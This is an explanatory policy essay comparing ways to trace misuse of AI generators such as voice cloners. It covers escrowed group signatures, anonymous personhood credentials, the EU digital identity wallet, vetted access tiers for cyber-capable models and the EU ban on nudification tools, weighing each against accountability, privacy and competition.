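Escrow keeps the link to a user's real name but gives control of it to someone other than the provider. The cryptographic tool for this is the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. A member signs anonymously on behalf of a group, and a designated manager can identify the signer in a later dispute, as Camenisch summarises in *Efficient and Generalized Group Signatures*. Each member has a secret key for signing, and one public key is used to check the whole group's signatures, according to *Foundations of Group Signatures*.

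For a voice generator, it could work like this:

1. A user shows her passport to an enrolment office that has nothing to do with AI companies. She receives a secret signing key and the office's certificate for it.
2. Her software signs each request she sends. The signature contains her identity, encrypted so that only an appointed opener can read it, and a proof that the encrypted identity belongs to the certified member who is signing.
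3. The provider checks the signature against the group's public key. It learns that some enrolled person signed, and nothing about which one. It stores the signature with its record of the clip.
4. If the clip turns out to be a fraud, a court orders the provider to hand over the signature and the opener to decrypt it.

In a well-designed group signature scheme, even the group manager can't forge a signature that points to an innocent member, which is a better guarantee than any watermark offers. Someone who steals a member's key can still sign as her. Signature size is no obstacle, since Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) built group signatures about as long as an ordinary RSA signature.

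In a basic scheme, only the opener can tell whether two signatures come from the same person. A provider therefore couldn't ban anyone, because it couldn't recognize a banned user's later requests. A practical version would give each user one fixed pseudonym per provider.

The opener has enormous power, so it makes sense to split its key. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three bodies should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that starts at 7, such as

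$$f(x) = 7 + 4x$$

and give the bodies the values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can extend the line back to zero and find the 7. A body that knows only the 15 can draw a line from its point to any starting number, so it has learned nothing. (Real schemes do this with enormous numbers and remainders after division.) To require three bodies, one uses a curve that takes three points to fix. The bodies don't even have to reassemble the key. Each can use its share to do part of the decryption of a single signature, and the parts combine into one name.

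When several bodies must cooperate to identify someone, it matters a great deal whether they are independent of one another. In the Chinese identity system for AI agents, naming an owner takes two agencies, but both answer to the same government. A court, a data protection authority and a parliamentary ombudsman would be harder to pressure jointly. They would also be slower, which would be a problem ten days before an election.

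The main objection to escrow is that someone will abuse it or widen its use. The cryptography sets how many bodies must agree to open a signature, but it doesn't restrict their reasons for opening it. A parliament that sets up escrow for election fraud can later add copyright infringement or insulting the president, and the new grounds would also apply to signatures already in the providers' logs. A thief who obtained the logs and enough shares of the key could identify everyone in them at once. One partial remedy is to change the opener's key every few months and destroy the old shares, so that no one can open older signatures.

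The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, is a discouraging precedent. It would have encrypted phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass this key escrow and keep the encryption, and the plan collapsed. Group signatures are less vulnerable to this kind of bypass because the provider checks the proof before it generates anything.

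### Credentials that prove one thing

An anonymous credential lets a user prove a single fact about herself, such as being an adult, in a way that nobody can trace to her name.

An ordinary signed certificate lets companies link its uses because a digital signature is itself a unique identifier, according to slides from HPI, a German computer science institute. If a phone shows the same signed proof of age to a chatbot and a dating site, the two companies can match them. An issuer can provide many single-use copies instead, but that is costly, and the issuer and a company can still identify the holder by combining their records.

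The better method is a zero-knowledge proof, which HPI defines as one that reveals nothing beyond the validity of the statement being proved. The phone proves that it holds a validly signed document with a birth date before a certain day, without showing the document or the signature.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, apply the idea to the problem of telling people from AI online. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then show a service that she is a real person and gets a pseudonym that stays the same on that service but can't be matched with her pseudonyms elsewhere. One standard way to make such a pseudonym is

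$$P = H(\text{service})^{x} \bmod p$$

where *x* is a secret number in the credential, *H* turns the service's name into a number, and *p* is a very large prime. The same person always gets the same *P* at the same service, so she can't open a second account there after a ban. Two services that compare their lists can't tell which entries share an *x*.

This design would have helped against the banned operator who returned to Claude within days. It does much less about the faked clip, because police who trace the clip get a pseudonym that nobody can link to a name. The design therefore keeps repeat offenders out without holding anyone accountable for what they did.

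People can also lend or sell these credentials. In a country of 50 million adults, if one in a thousand sold theirs, buyers would have 50,000 accounts in the names of real people. Sellers would run little risk because the privacy that protects honest users would also hide them. Phones can make this harder by locking the credential's secret in a chip that opens only with the owner's face or fingerprint. Services can also limit each pseudonym's daily use, but neither measure stops people from being paid to type prompts for others.

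### The European wallet in December 2026

The EU digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents, is the largest attempt to give people something like an anonymous credential. It will be voluntary and generally free, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*.

The EU's digital identity wallet is running late. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, Euronews reported in *EU digital wallet* (2026). A tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, still listed three countries with wallets in production on 26 October, 8 with public pilots and 22 with closed pilots, though it includes some countries outside the EU. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026),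 a Latvian official expects practically no country to meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission hasn't finished the certification rules. That forecast may be compatible with three countries already having wallets if a country can run a wallet before it is certified.

The privacy dispute matters more for AI services than the delay. The law requires techniques that prevent a person's uses of the wallet from being linked when she doesn't have to identify herself. Partisia, a cryptography company with an interest in selling better methods, argues in *A cryptographer's feedback on the European Digital Identity framework* that the chosen document standard still allows those uses to be linked. Digital rights groups told Euronews for *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

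The wallet also shows how a safeguard can weaken after a parliament has voted for it. EDRi's *The eID Wallet still doesn’t deserve your full trust* explains that the regulation sets only the framework, and later implementing acts fix the data formats, protocols and security requirements. The Austrian campaign group epicenter.works warned that draft acts would let companies request far more data than they need, according to heise online's *EU Commission undermines data protection of digital wallet*. The group's *Amendments* would require every company that queries wallets to carry a registration certificate, so that a wallet can recognise an illegal request.

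### One check for many providers

A wallet provider, a bank or a specialist company could also check a person once and then confirm the result to any provider that asks. If each confirmation cost five cents instead of $1.50, the service in the earlier example, with 20 free users for every paying one, would spend about $1 on checks per paying customer instead of $31.50. That would reduce the newcomer's disadvantage against a company that already knows its users.

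Users often go through vetting more than once. Escape, a security company, joined OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted security users in the same month. Anthropic's approval doesn't carry over between accounts held by the same company.

The obstacle to reusing identity checks is liability. International banking standards let a bank rely on another firm's customer check but leave the bank responsible for mistakes, which gives it a reason to check again. A law could instead protect AI providers from liability when they accept, in good faith, a certified confirmation that a user has been checked.

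Reusing one identity check across providers also creates risks. A company that checks everyone once holds everyone's documents, and it can see which services each person joins unless it issues anonymous credentials. A wrongful refusal would shut someone out of every provider at once. The EU wallet would spread the risk of holding everyone's documents across many national systems. According to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, businesses in regulated sectors must accept the wallet about a year after the December deadline. OpenAI would have to start accepting digital IDs in its developer checks before developers could use the wallet there.

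### Checks only for dangerous capabilities

A rule can require a lot of information from a few people instead of less from everybody. AI companies already do this to control access to hacking capabilities. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

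Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the application route for security work:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
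| Specialized | Tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals go through Anthropic's usual ID check, and organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention by default, so these customers give up more privacy than ordinary users. Anthropic plans a version that keeps prompts on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there.

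Identity checks alone don't prevent the use of stolen API keys, so the programme also limits how long keys last. Applicants must confirm that they replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December the programme will ban long-lived keys even in its lowest tier.

OpenAI's approach covers more people. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, OpenAI planned to expand access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and it wants objective, increasingly automated criteria because it doesn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its most permissive models still go to a smaller group, and a later one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, started as a limited preview in May (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)).

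Competition suffers in a different way here, because the provider chooses which competing customers get the best tools. Anthropic's first round in April covered about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June, more than 200 were covered, after two months of lobbying by companies seeking access, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Published criteria are better than lobbying, but they favour established firms. For example, a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for a year and employ two certified testers before it can apply for the Red Team tier.

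Some customers may not need direct access to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a way for business customers to have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs without such access.

Few lawful users would leave over such checks, since most never encounter them and the rest want the strongest model. Attackers can switch to other providers, and they won't wait long for an equally strong model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A statute that listed today's dangerous models would therefore soon cover too few, and one that set its threshold at today's level of danger would soon cover much of the market.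 Companies can revise their own tiers, as Anthropic did in October, much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

### Exemptions for small providers

A law could also cover everyone's requests, but only on large services. The EU's recent amendments to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), go some way in this direction. They open a simplified quality-management route, previously only for the very smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones. They also extend some relief to slightly larger companies, so that growth doesn't suddenly bring the full burden.

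Exempting small providers reduces their paperwork but makes content harder to trace. A voice generator with 5,000 users can fake a candidate as well as one with 50 million. Size thresholds can also change, as South Korea's did. A better compromise would require small providers to mark their output and keep the table linking it to accounts, with identity checks required only of large providers.

### Rules for the tool instead of the user

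The EU's ban on "nudification" tools does not involve identifying users. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Jarovsky notes that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

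According to the European Union's explanation of the ban, offering a tool intended for such material is illegal. A provider of a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material breaks the law only if it lacks reasonable safeguards, such as cleaned training data, refusals, filters or a way to report abuse. A provider that runs its model through a website may also have to follow up reports of misuse, as far as privacy law allows.

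The ban also applies to organisations that use a tool for this purpose. But the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so a schoolboy who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph would probably fall under national criminal law instead.

Open-weight models were the hard case for the EU's ban. Before the EU adopted it, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German research and campaign group, warned that the ban could make open-source developers liable for what strangers do with their models. The final text partly addresses this concern. Developers must guard against foreseeable tricks that need no significant technical modification, and their later duties depend on how they released the model. They probably do not have to prevent someone from training an add-on on 20 photographs.

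This ban suits the many cases where people need a simple website to make intimate images for them. Ordinary users lose almost no privacy, although a tool that makes such images lawfully has to collect proof that the person pictured consented. The ban is weak against foreign sites that ignore it and models that people have already downloaded. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

A rule for voice generators could require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before the service clones the voice. The provider could then tell whether the speaker agreed, which it can't do from a sample alone. Someone trying to fake a candidate's promise to close a hospital could no longer clone the voice from recorded speeches, although they might fool the check with a clone from another tool.

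### The four main designs and the faked clip

| Design | Accountability | Privacy | Competition | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full real-name tracing | The provider can name the account holder | Thieves, police and litigants can find names and chats together | Every provider pays, and firms that already know their users gain | Probably the most |
| Escrow | The same name, more slowly, if enough key-holders agree | The provider has no name, but misuse of the opener's key could expose everyone | One enrolment can serve all providers | Perhaps nearly as much, since users must still show ID to someone |
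| Provider-only marks | Whatever the account contains | No new documents, though records last longer | Cheap for small firms | Little |
| Checks limited by risk | Strong for dangerous capabilities, none for the rest | Heavy for a few, unchanged for most | Providers choose who gets the strongest tools | Little among lawful users; attackers look for other models |

Escrow gets a cautious entry in the last column because even a privacy-protecting age check in Louisiana seems to have driven many visitors away.

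None of the four designs helps police if the maker of the hospital clip used a foreign service that doesn't verify users or ran a model at home. The designs differ only when the maker used a voice generator that obeys the law.

Suppose police want to know who made an AI-generated clip posted shortly before a vote. With real-name tracing, they could have a name as soon as the provider matched the clip. With escrow, they would get the same name only after the key-holders had met. If that took two weeks, the vote would be over, but the delay would not hurt a prosecution. Marks that identify only the provider would work equally well if the maker had paid by card, because his bank knows who he is, but they would fail if he had used a free account behind a VPN.

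Existing risk-limited checks would not cover voice cloning, because it isn't on any current list of dangerous capabilities. A legislature could add it. People would then have to show ID only to upload a recording of someone's voice, not to ask a chatbot about a health problem or a debt.
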